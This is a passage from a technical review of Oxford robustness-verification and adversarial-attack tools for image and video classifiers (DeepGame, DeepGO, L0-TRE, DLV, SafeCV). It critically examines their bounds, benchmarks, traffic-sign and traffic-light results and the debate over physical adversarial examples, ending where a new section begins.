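Wu and colleagues also measured feature robustness, in which an opponent decides where the picture may change. They divided a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship into ten features by how strongly each pixel affected the network's output. MCTS computed an upper bound for each feature, and the largest was the upper bound for the whole picture.

| Iteration | Upper bound (L2) | Most robust feature so far |
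|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | Feature 4 |
| 2 | 1.94 | Feature 8 |
| 3 | 1.75 | Feature 9 |

The lower bound was 0.48, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about 3.6. However, Wu and colleagues also write that the bound for Feature 4 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 in three iterations. The picture's lower bound is the largest of its features' lower bounds, so it should be at least 0.56, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

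This gap is much smaller than the one for the handwritten 4, but the two runs measured different things. If the ten features are about the same size, each contains about 307 of the picture's 3,072 values, which leaves far fewer combinations to search. The calculation also uses the simpler version of the game, in which the whole attack is limited to one feature, so 1.75 is not necessarily an upper bound for the full game.

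The ship image's maximum safe radius is at most 1 under L2, because changing a single value in Feature 1, 2 or 3 was enough to cause an error, and no value can change by more than 1. The radius may be well below 0.48, so a feature robustness of at least 0.48 does not mean that the image is safe within that distance.

The other example was a 48-by-48-pixel image of a "speed limit 70" sign. Changing one pixel in any of Features 1 to 5 made the network misclassify the sign, and Feature 1 became fragile at an L1 distance above 0.79. For at least one of the ten features, MCTS found no adversarial example, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the sign has at least one robust feature.

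The evidence they describe does not prove this, because MCTS may have missed an adversarial example in that feature.

Wu and colleagues report that each iteration of these runs took seconds to minutes for small features and sometimes hours for large ones. When the radius d was small enough, the computation always finished in minutes, because every play soon left the ball of radius d.

### Why upper bounds improve faster

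An upper bound improves as soon as the search finds a closer adversarial example. MCTS plays each simulated game to the end, so even its first iteration can find one. In the ship run, three iterations reduced the upper bound by about a quarter.

A lower bound requires evidence about every picture within that distance. In the pseudocode for A*, each pass expands one picture by moving its values, one at a time, one step up and one step down. For an MNIST picture, that gives up to 784 × 2 = 1,568 new pictures, which make up depth 1 of the tree. A* has to expand all of them to complete depth 2, which contains about 1.2 million different pictures, and then expand all of those to complete depth 3.

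Each of these early levels therefore takes hundreds of times as much work as the one before, but raises the bound by at most one step, and by even less under L2. If τ is one grey level, an adversarial example at a distance of 2.84 could be about 20,000 steps from the original, because each of the 784 pixels might change by 26 grey levels. A search by depth alone would have to reach that depth to bring the lower bound up to the upper one.

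A* can avoid some of this work if its heuristic, the margin divided by H, estimates the remaining distance well. But a loose Lipschitz constant makes H large and the estimate close to zero. The heuristic then barely distinguishes between images at the same distance, so A* has to search outwards through nearly all of them.

### Complexity and the size of the tree

Wu and colleagues prove that solving either game exactly takes time polynomial in d/τ and exponential in n, the number of input dimensions. Their proof counts the positions in the game. Player I has one position for each grid image, and Player II has one for each pair of an image and a feature. Solving a game takes time polynomial in the number of positions, so the running time depends mainly on the size of the grid.

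Under L∞, the grid is easy to count. If the ball extends m = d/τ steps in each direction, each dimension has 2m + 1 possible values, and the grid has

(2m + 1)ⁿ

pictures, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. For a fixed n, this is a polynomial in m, but its degree is n. An MNIST picture therefore gives a polynomial of degree 784. When m is large, doubling it multiplies the number of pictures by almost 2⁷⁸⁴, a number with 237 digits. "Polynomial in d/τ" is correct, but it does not make a fine grid affordable.

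The searches work on a tree of plays, and Wu and colleagues estimate its size as nʰ, where h is the length of the longest play that has not yet ended. They give rough figures of 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for ImageNet and 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

The bases of 50,000 and 1,000 are close to the number of pixels in an ImageNet image and a CIFAR-10 image, respectively. Counting each colour value separately, with two directions of change, would give a larger estimate. But the tree counts the same image many times, because 20 changes to different pixels can be made in 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) orders. A search that skips images it has already tested can avoid this repetition.

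The choice of h also implies large steps. Twenty steps of one grey level can move an image by at most 20/255, or 0.078, under L2, so a play of that length could not reach the adversarial example found at 2.84. The estimate of 10⁶⁰ fits a coarse search, such as one that switches pixels between black and white. A tree with one-level steps and a radius of 2.84 would be far larger.

### Adding dimensions under a fixed budget

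Wu and colleagues used the same handwritten 4 to test how the number of dimensions affects the bounds. They divided it into ten features and let DeepGame change two of them, then three, up to all ten, starting with the features that had the fewest dimensions. Each setting ran for 10 MCTS iterations and 1,000 A* iterations. The gap between the upper and lower bounds under L2 widened as they added features.

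Adding features cannot increase the true maximum safe radius, because every earlier change remains possible, but it may reduce the radius if the new pixels allow a closer adversarial example. Any rise in the upper bound must therefore come from the search, which spreads the same 10 iterations over more possible changes.

The A* lower bound weakens quickly as the search covers more pixels, because the search is limited to 1,000 iterations. If each iteration expands one picture, as in the pseudocode, a search over 100 pixels needs at most 201 iterations to complete depth 2. A search over all 784 pixels can need up to 1,569, so it may complete only depth 1 within the limit.

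The test used one picture and one network, and Wu and colleagues do not report repeated runs, although MCTS is random. The result agrees in direction with the complexity theorem, but one picture is not enough to show how fast the gap grows on other pictures.

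## Related Oxford bounds: output ranges, pixel counts and video

Three other Oxford methods from the same years differ from DeepGame in how they restrict or measure changes to an input. DeepGO lets a few chosen pixels take any value and bounds the network's confidence, L0-TRE counts how many pixels must change to cause an error, and a method for video measures changes in motion.

### DeepGO: the range of an output

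DeepGO takes a set of inputs and a function of the network's outputs, such as the confidence in one class, and computes the function's lowest and highest values on that set. Ruan and colleagues call this a reachability problem, because a continuous network also reaches every value in between.

The range of the margin can be used to verify safety if the margin is always measured for the original class, so that it is negative when another class scores higher. If the minimum margin over the set is above zero, the network gives every input in the set the same class.

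Suppose only one pixel varies and the margin w changes by at most K per unit of that pixel. If DeepGO has evaluated the network at pixel values a and b, the margin between them can't fall below

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

On a graph, two lines slope down from the evaluated points and meet at height z. DeepGO next evaluates the network at the input where they meet, which replaces that low point with two higher ones. It then repeats this at whichever low point is now the lowest. The height of the lowest one is a lower bound on the minimum, and the smallest margin found so far is an upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε.

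In the toy picture from the introduction, suppose the first pixel, originally 0.8, can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The tight value of K is about 1/2, but suppose we know only the looser value of 1.

| Pixel values tested so far | Margins | Lower bound on the minimum | Upper bound on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 1 | 0.100 and 0.380 | −0.060 | 0.100 |
| 0.4, 0.56 and 1 | 0.100, 0.178 and 0.380 | 0.059 | 0.100 |

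After two evaluations, the minimum could still be negative. The third raises the lower bound above zero, which proves that the answer stays A for every value of the pixel in that interval. With K = 1/2, two evaluations would have been enough.

When several pixels vary, DeepGO nests one search inside another. Each evaluation in the search over the first pixel requires a complete search over the second, and so on. If every search took ten evaluations, two pixels would take 100 evaluations and eight would take 100 million. Ruan and colleagues use an adaptive version that works on whichever subproblem looks most promising, but *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* still describes the number of varied dimensions as DeepGO's limitation.

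The proof also requires a sound K. Ruan and colleagues derive constants for common layers from their weights, but propose a practical shortcut that sets K to the steepest slope between neighbouring test points, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. They argue that this preserves convergence because K exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many evaluations.

DeepGO stops after finitely many evaluations, however. Taken literally, the formula gives K = 0 if the first two evaluations return the same value. The bounds then coincide and the search ends, even if the margin dips below zero between the two points. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of update. A range computed this way is an estimate unless someone shows separately that K is large enough.

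### DeepGO's experiments

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with SHERLOCK and Reluplex, two verifiers based on solving constraints, on six small networks with two inputs each. DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds per network. SHERLOCK took between 1.9 seconds and almost ten minutes, and Reluplex finished only two of the six before its time limit. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex came from an earlier paper and were measured on a more powerful computer. But having only two inputs favours DeepGO, because its running time depends mainly on the number of inputs, while that of constraint solving depends on the number of neurons.

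The image experiments used seven MNIST networks with 5 to 19 layers and pictures reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Ruan and colleagues chose four groups of eight pixels by hand. In each of 20 pictures, they let the pixels in one group at a time take any values from 0 to 1 and kept the other 188 fixed. None of the seven networks was safe for every picture and group.

For one picture of a 0, the network's original confidence was 99.95%, and DeepGO gave a range of 74.36% to 99.98%. If the confidence in 0 never falls below 74.36%, no other class can exceed 25.64%, so Ruan and colleagues conclude that the network is safe for that group. The tolerance was 0.05. If it applied to the whole computation, the true minimum would still be above 69%. If it applied at each of the eight nested levels, their error analysis would allow a total error of 0.4, and the minimum could be as low as 34%, which is too low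 to rule out another class scoring higher. They do not say which applies.

For a picture of a 9, one network's confidence ranged from 94.2% to 100%, and another's from 1.8% to 100%. The second network misclassifies an adversarial version of the picture as an 8.

Ruan and colleagues list DeepGO as applicable to networks with millions of neurons, but they report no test on a network that large, and they leave models trained on ImageNet to future work.

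### L0-TRE: changing sets of pixels

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, study how many pixels must change before a network makes an error. They called their tool L0-TRE, then renamed it DeepTRE in the 2019 conference version of the paper.

DeepGame's Lipschitz grid doesn't cover the L0 distance, because rounding an image to the grid can change every pixel. L0-TRE instead fixes which t pixels may change. Those pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, so a grid and a Lipschitz constant can be used on them.

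For each t, starting at 1, the tool carries out these steps:

1. It lists every set of t pixels.
2. For each set, it tries a grid of values and keeps the picture with the lowest confidence in the original class.
3. It sorts these pictures by how far the confidence has dropped.
4. It checks the class of the picture with the largest drop. If the class is unchanged, the lower bound becomes t. If it has changed, an adversarial example exists at t changes.

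To find an upper bound, L0-TRE combines the changes from the sorted list, starting with the largest drop, until the class changes. It then undoes any unnecessary changes.

Suppose the toy network receives a picture with a white top row and a black bottom row. The top sum exceeds the bottom sum by 2, and changing one pixel can reduce the difference by at most 1, so the answer stays A. Combining two such changes produces a tie, which the network labels B. The nearest adversarial example is therefore exactly two pixels away, and the tool establishes this by testing only single pixels.

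Ruan and colleagues define the maximum safe radius (MSR) as the largest number of changes that is still safe, so they would give this picture an MSR of 1. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, its MSR is 2.

The number of test pictures grows quickly with t. With four values per pixel, it is:

| Picture | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 grey pixels | 784 | 305,760 | 79 million |
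| 28 × 28 grey pixels | 3,136 | 4.9 million | 5.1 billion |
| 224 × 224, each colour value separate | 602,112 | 181 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

L0-TRE packs the test pictures into large arrays that a graphics processor processes in parallel. This made it 38 times faster on an MNIST network and 93 times faster on a CIFAR-10 network. Ruan and colleagues still stopped at t = 3 for the smallest pictures, t = 2 for standard MNIST and t = 1 for ImageNet.

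### Two gaps in the lower bound

The check in step 4 can fail when a network has more than two classes. This follows from the published procedure, though the paper does not mention it. Suppose that, for an image classified as A, changing one pixel gives confidences of 40% in A and 30% each in B and C, while changing another gives 45% in A and 55% in B. The first change lowers confidence in A more, but the network still outputs A. L0-TRE would then raise the lower bound to 1, although the second change produces an adversarial example.

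The paper's proof assumes that if a smaller drop changes the class, a larger one does too. Sorting by the margin instead of by the confidence in one class would fix the method.

The grid is also coarse, with steps of 0.25 or 0.3 in the main experiments, so each pixel took only three or four values. Ruan and colleagues prove that the grid minimum differs from the true minimum by no more than the Lipschitz constant times half a grid step (measured across all the varied pixels). Their lower-bound test doesn't subtract this error, so it can miss an adversarial example between the tested values. When only one pixel changes, this problem is easy to avoid by testing every grey level of every pixel.

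Ruan and colleagues also claim to prove that computing the radius is NP-hard. Their argument shows only that a full grid search takes exponential time, which does not rule out a faster method.

### "Global" robustness as an average

L0-TRE can process a whole test set at once. Ruan and colleagues define a network's global robustness as the average MSR over the images in that set. This is an average of worst cases, because each image's radius reflects the worst change to that image.

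On 5,300 of the small MNIST pictures, the estimate (the midpoint between the average lower and upper bounds) was 1.97 pixels at t = 1 and 2.1 at t = 3. Single-pixel tests came within 7% of the t = 3 estimate and took less than 0.1 seconds per picture. The hardest picture shown began with an upper bound of 27 pixels, and its uncertainty fell from 26 to 1 when t rose from 1 to 2.

The average doesn't guarantee a minimum radius for any individual picture. If half the pictures had a radius of 0 and the other half a radius of 4, the average would be 2, although changing one pixel could fool the network on half the set. Ruan and colleagues write in the 2019 version that global robustness aims to capture the "worst case" radius among a set of inputs, but their formula does not do this. The result also doesn't cover every possible picture, despite the word "global". If the test pictures are a random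 sample, their average estimates the average for similar pictures, but the paper gives no confidence interval.

An average is more useful for comparing networks. Ruan and colleagues tested seven MNIST architectures on 1,000 pictures and found that accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Two networks with test accuracies of 97.75% and 98.38% were more robust than two with 99.13% and 99.41%. They also suggest that too many convolutional layers reduce robustness and that batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, may increase it. They report only one trained network for each architecture, so chance differences in training could explain some of these results.

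The ImageNet experiment compared five networks on one picture and gave robustness values of 2 for AlexNet and 15 for VGG-16. The search stopped at t = 1, so even a sound lower bound would rule out only single changes, and the 15 is an estimate rather than a proved radius.

The 2019 paper proposes L0 as a stand-in for physical attacks such as a sticker on a street sign. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker changes 400 pixels, far more than the one to three that L0-TRE searched exhaustively. L0-TRE's upper bounds can reveal weaknesses to such changes, but its lower bounds are much too small to rule those weaknesses out.

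### From pixels to motion

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) extended DeepGame's approach to networks that classify short videos. Wu calls the tool DeepVideo. The network they tested uses VGG16 to process each frame, then classifies the sequence with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier frames. The videos came from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 kinds of human action, and the network received one frame per second of video.

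Instead of changing pixels directly, the method changes the optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between one frame and the next. If a ball appears three pixels farther right in the next frame, the flow at that point is three pixels to the right. The estimate rests on the equation

fₓu + fᵧv + fₜ = 0

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical motion, fₓ and fᵧ describe how brightness varies across the frame, and fₜ describes how it varies over time. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so flow algorithms add assumptions, for example that neighbouring points move similarly.

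A video with five frames has four flows. In the game, Player I selects one of them and Player II moves values within it by steps of τ. The tool applies the altered flow to the original frames and classifies the result. The players cooperate, so the best play gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example on a grid of flows.

For upper bounds, Wu and Kwiatkowska replace Monte Carlo tree search with a search guided by gradients. They estimate the gradients by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about 30 minutes per frame. For lower bounds they again use A*, but they estimate the remaining distance as the width of a grid cell. This estimate is the same for every node, so it does not affect the order of the search, which explores the nearest flows first.

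| Video | Lower bound (L2) | Upper bound (L2) | Upper ÷ lower | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 | 5,670.31 | 107 | Front crawl |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 | 2,100.45 | 14 | Front crawl |

The upper bounds come from 20 iterations of the gradient search, and the lower bounds from 1,000 iterations of A* for the hammer throw and 1,500 for the gymnastics. In a third video, hard-to-see changes to the flow changed the classification from "long jump" (100% confidence) to "floor gymnastics" (86.1%).

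### What the video bounds cover

Wu and Kwiatkowska call changes within the lower bound "absolutely safe" and say this includes all inputs, not just those on the grid. Their argument omits several steps. Their condition on τ uses distances between videos, while the grid error uses distances between flows. They note that the relation between these two distances depends on the flow extraction method, but leave it open.

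Distance between flows is also a poor measure of how similar two videos are. If two videos each show a different still photograph for five seconds, both have zero flow, so the distance between their flows is zero even if the network gives them different classes. A guarantee can therefore apply only to the videos that the tool builds from the original frames, not to every video with a similar flow.

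The lower bound of 52.95 must come from large steps, from moves that alter many positions at once, or from a search limited to selected positions. A 224-by-224 flow has 50,176 positions, so there are 100,352 ways to move one position up or down by one step. A search of 1,000 iterations cannot expand them all, and if it covered every position, it would not get beyond a distance of about √2 · τ. Wu and Kwiatkowska do not report τ.

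They also tested uniform changes in brightness and obtained a lower bound of 548.68 after ten iterations. This is almost exactly the L2 distance that results from brightening every colour value in two frames by one level, since √(2 × 150,528) is 548.69. If that is where the number comes from, the proved change in brightness is too small to see.

### Comparing the three methods

As with DeepGame, a "safe" result from any of the three extends beyond the tested inputs only with a sound Lipschitz constant.

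| | DeepGO | L0-TRE | Video method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | None; a range for each chosen pixel | L0 | L1, L2 or L∞ between flows; L2 in the tests |
| Knowledge of the network | Outputs and a Lipschitz constant | Outputs; a Lipschitz constant for values between tests | Outputs, including the loss; a Lipschitz constant for flows between tests |
| Result, if its conditions hold | Range of an output over the chosen set | Number of pixel changes that cannot alter the class | Distance within which altered flows cannot change the class |
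| Largest search reported | 8 of 196 pixels, up to 19 layers | Any 3 of 196 pixels, any 2 of 784, or single changes on ImageNet | Flows between 224 × 224 frames, with VGG16 and a recurrent network |

These results are hard to rank against DeepGame's because they cover different changes. A sound L0 bound of three would cover switching any three pixels from black to white, an L2 distance of 1.73, which is far outside DeepGame's lower bound of 0.012 for the handwritten 4. But it would not cover changing four pixels by one grey level each, an L2 distance of only 0.008, which is within that bound.

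## Adversarial examples found: attack comparisons and traffic networks

The flaws in the lower bounds do not affect the adversarial examples that the Oxford tools found. Anyone with a copy of the network can check an example by running the network on the original and altered images and measuring the distance between them. That distance is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius (MSR). A search that finds no adversarial example proves safety only if it was exhaustive.

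The group compared its tools with other attacks of the period in three papers published between 2017 and 2020. When two tools attack the same network and images, the better one finds adversarial examples that are, on average, closer to the original images.

### DLV against FGSM and JSMA

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two attacks that use the network's gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) calculates how strongly each pixel affects the class scores and changes the most influential pixels first, in steps of size θ.

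The main test used 500 random MNIST images. DLV searched the first hidden layer in a single fixed order, with a limit on how many values it could change.

| Tool and setting | Success rate | Average L2 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, up to 75 values | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
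| DLV, up to 150 values | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, up to 450 values | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The averages include only the images on which an attack succeeded. FGSM with ε = 0.1 has the smallest L2 distance in the table, but it fooled the network on only about one image in six, presumably the easiest ones. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the settings that succeeded on at least 97% of images. Among these, JSMA made the smallest changes, followed by DLV and then FGSM. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it targeted each of the ten classes, so Huang and colleagues consider the times similar. FGSM was the fastest.

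DLV's success rates also show that a failed search is weak evidence that an image has no adversarial example. DLV found none for almost half the images when limited to 75 values, but failed on only 2% when the limit was 450.

The table's rates of 17.5%, 70.9% and 52.3% are impossible with exactly 500 images, since each image counts for 0.2%, so some runs probably used a different number. The distances also appear to be averages per pixel, although Huang and colleagues do not say so. If FGSM changed all 784 pixels by 0.1, the usual L1 distance would be 78.4, far above the reported 0.06. An average of 0.06 makes sense if about 60% of the pixels changed, since FGSM cannot darken pixels that are already black. If the distances are per-pixel averages, comparing them with distances elsewhere means multiplying the L1 figures by 784 and the L2 figures by 28. DLV's average L2 distance at 450 values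 then becomes about 7.6, and JSMA's about 3.1.

In a separate test on one handwritten 7, DLV found a closer adversarial example than JSMA. This time DLV used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to search the input pixels in many different orders. Both tools changed the network's classification to "3", JSMA at an L2 distance of 0.17 and DLV at 0.14. If every changed pixel went all the way from black to white or back, these distances would correspond to about 23 and 15 pixels. FGSM needed ε = 0.4 to change the classification, which became "9". The test shows that JSMA's greedy choices can miss a closer adversarial example, but one image is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

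### SafeCV against CW and JSMA

Wicker and colleagues measured L0, the number of changes, on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. SafeCV had one minute per image. The strongest of the three competing attacks was CW, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which uses gradient-based optimisation to search for the smallest change that causes an error. The other two were variants of JSMA.

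| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 20 |

SafeCV needed fewer changes than JSMA but more than CW. This is a good result for a tool that uses only the network's outputs, since JSMA and CW both use its gradients.

However, Wicker and colleagues ran only SafeCV themselves and copied the other figures from Carlini and Wagner's paper, so the tools may not have attacked the same pictures or networks. Their main text describes an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, but their appendix lists one with four, which they say the CW and JSMA papers used. It is unclear which network produced SafeCV's figure of 14.1.

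The CIFAR-10 column also mixes two units. Wicker and colleagues note that CW's 5.8 counts changed pixels, while the other figures count changed dimensions. CW therefore changed between 5.8 and 17.4 dimensions. SafeCV's 9 falls inside that range, so it is unclear from the table which tool made the smaller changes. SafeCV changes all three dimensions of a pixel in each move, so 9 dimensions could be as few as three pixels.

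SafeCV also found adversarial examples for VGG16, the large ImageNet network. It made the network label a crutch as a bakery after 143 pixel changes and a pinwheel as a radio telescope after 287. The larger number is less than 0.6% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image, but both numbers come from short runs and are only upper bounds on the changes needed.

### DeepGame against five tools

Wu and colleagues ran all the tools themselves, on the same networks and computer. They took the first 1,000 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept those that the network classified correctly, and set a ten-minute limit. Excluding misclassified images matters because some tools count them as adversarial examples at distance zero. All distances are measured in changed pixels.

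| Tool | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame made the smallest changes on MNIST, about 14% smaller than CW's. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE, the group's tool for counting pixel changes, did slightly better than DeepGame and was about 20 times faster.

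Wu and colleagues computed DeepGame's scores with A*, which DeepGame otherwise uses for lower bounds, but they multiplied the estimated remaining distance by a constant. This makes the estimate inadmissible, meaning it can be too high. The search then favours images whose class is close to changing, so it finds an adversarial example sooner but may miss a closer one. The averages of 6.11 and 2.86 are therefore averages of upper bounds and do not guarantee that fewer changes would be safe.

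The settings may have weakened the results of some competing methods. Wu and colleagues limited CW to 100 iterations, and it used about 17 seconds of the ten minutes available, so a longer run might have found smaller changes. They ran DLV on the input pixels with MCTS and image features, not on the hidden layers for which Huang and colleagues designed it.

They also report no success rates. An attack that fails on difficult images can have a low average distance, as FGSM did in the DLV comparison. DeepGame's search stopped at 30 changes, so it could not find a distance as large as JSMA's average. This limit probably had little effect on MNIST, where DeepGame's distances had a standard deviation of only 2.48, but readers cannot check this without success rates.

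### Different scores for the same tools

Several tools have very different scores in the two L0 comparisons. SafeCV's MNIST average is 14.1 in its own paper and 27.96 in the DeepGame paper, although all three SafeCV authors also worked on DeepGame. JSMA's average is 17 or 20 in the SafeCV paper and 33.86 in the DeepGame paper, and Wicker and colleagues also quote an average of 40 from the original JSMA paper. Neither paper explains the differences. The test images, the implementations and the time each tool spent on an image all differed, and the networks may have differed too.

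SafeCV's CIFAR-10 scores of 9 and 9.19 are labelled in different units, the first in dimensions and the second in pixels. If both labels are right, the second score could represent up to about three times as many changed dimensions as the first, because each pixel has three colour channels.

It would therefore be a mistake to merge the tables and conclude, for example, that DeepGame's changes (6.11) were less than half the size of SafeCV's (14.1). Within each comparison on MNIST, CW made smaller changes than SafeCV, and SafeCV made smaller changes than JSMA. That order is better supported than any of the individual numbers. The DLV comparison cannot be added because it measures L1 and L2. JSMA made the smallest changes there and the largest in the DeepGame table, so its rank depends on the distance metric and the settings.

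### Traffic signs and traffic lights

Huang and colleagues also attacked a network trained on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign collection, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The network had recognised a stop sign with full confidence, but after DLV altered the image, it classified the sign as "speed limit 30" with 79% confidence. DLV also made the network classify a "speed limit 80" sign as "speed limit 30" with 99% confidence, and a "go right" sign as "go straight".

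The "speed limit 80" sign took a much smaller change than the stop sign, with an L1 distance of 0.004 against 0.045. If these are again averages, they correspond to switching about 12 and 138 of the picture's 3,072 colour values from black to white. The smaller change came with the higher confidence, 99%, so a confident answer does not show that a large change is needed to cause an error.

Wicker and colleagues tested a network that had won a competition run by Nexar, a dashboard-camera company. The competition released more than 18,000 photographs, each labelled "red", "green" or "null" for no traffic light. The network was more than 90% accurate. Its input is a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, which has 37,632 dimensions.

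On 1,000 of these images, SafeCV changed the class by altering 4.85 dimensions on average and took 0.303 seconds per image. In one case, changing a single pixel caused a red light to be classified as green with 90% confidence. The MSR of such an image, counted in pixels, is exactly one because no smaller change exists, so the upper bound is enough to determine it without searching for a lower bound.

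In a second test, Wicker and colleagues tried to make the network answer "green", the most dangerous error at a red light. They left out images it already classified as green. SafeCV succeeded on all 500 remaining images, with an average L0 distance of 3.23 and a time of 0.21 seconds per image. Since each move changes the three dimensions of one pixel, an average of 3.23 dimensions would mean a single pixel was enough for most of these images.

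Forcing one particular answer took fewer changes on average than causing any error, but the second test included no green images. For the same image, forcing a particular answer cannot be easier. If the first search needed no more changes than the second on the other 500 images, the green images must have needed at least 6.5 on average, which would mean that "green" was harder to change than the network's other answers. Wu and colleagues report the same Nexar figures in the DeepGame paper, so it adds no independent evidence.

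Wicker and colleagues suggest that a search this fast could run in a car and support decisions in real time. It could flag fragile decisions, but on this network a search for "green" would have flagged all 500 images, and so would not have separated good decisions from bad ones.

### The dispute over printed examples

All these attacks changed stored images. It is harder for an attacker who can only alter the scene in front of a camera, because distance, angle and light change every pixel. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that the attacks of the time would fail under these changes.

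The researchers photographed stop signs from a car and altered the pictures with three standard attacks. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They tested YOLO, an object detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them.

| Printed stop sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign attack | 57% | 29% |
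| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate, but at 1.5 metres YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only within a small range of distances, and that adversarial examples might have little practical effect.

Their own data give two reasons for caution. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so matching that rate is a low standard. They also printed 30 signs altered to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, and one of the attacks in that group became stronger with distance. YOLO detected 47% of its signs at 0.5 metres but 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 30% of the unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues explain that these changes were coarser and so remained visible from farther away.

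Wicker and colleagues replied with a counterexample. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford, used SafeCV to alter the pictures so that YOLO misclassified them, and printed one of the altered pictures. When they photographed the print from several angles and distances, YOLO labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves, television screens and, once, a pizza. It still recognised the traffic lights in the comparison photographs.

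One such print disproves the claim that adversarial examples never survive a change of view. It does not show how often they survive, and Wicker and colleagues give no success rate. They attribute the result to SIFT, the algorithm that SafeCV uses to choose where to search, because SIFT finds the same features at any scale or rotation. But finding the same places in a picture does not ensure that pixels altered there will still fool YOLO from a new angle, and the experiment did not compare these changes with changes made elsewhere. The test also used a photograph of a print, not an altered traffic light on a street.

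Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had fooled two sign classifiers by putting posters and stickers on stop signs. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, run on the same images and videos, detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifiers had received pictures cropped closely around the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign and rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern must work at many positions within the box.

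By then the four researchers no longer expected the problem to fade away, and wrote only that there was no evidence yet of a physical object that could fool a detector. Two months later, three of them produced that evidence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, although the changes had to be large. The earlier failures had therefore shown only that particular attacks were limited, not that the detectors were safe.

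Other groups soon confirmed the result. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that fool Faster R-CNN. A person would probably notice the changes but not be misled by them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports posters and stickers that make a detector miss a real stop sign, and inconspicuous stickers that make it detect a stop sign where there is none. These changes are far larger than the distances for which DeepGame reported lower bounds.

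Researchers then turned from whether physical attacks were possible to whether they mattered. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Wind can also blow signs over, so a control system that depends on detecting every sign is unsafe even without an attacker. This is a strong objection to using stop signs as the main reason for studying small changes. It applies less well to false signs, or to a red light that a network classifies as green, because the car then receives wrong information instead of none.

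A vehicle's camera also captures an object in many successive frames. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects between frames makes attacks harder, but that carefully made examples still succeed. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a false lane into oncoming traffic. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), Yan and Yin still call adversarial examples a huge risk.

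The most direct evidence on road signs comes from tests of commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but succeeded much less often overall than expected. A likely reason is that many commercial systems remember signs they have already detected, so fooling the network in some frames does not necessarily fool the system.

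## Outside assessments and comparison with other verifiers

Several groups besides Oxford began verifying neural networks around 2017. Most reasoned about whole sets of images at once, using constraint solvers or bounds on each layer, instead of testing individual points in a region.

### How surveys classify DLV and DeepGame

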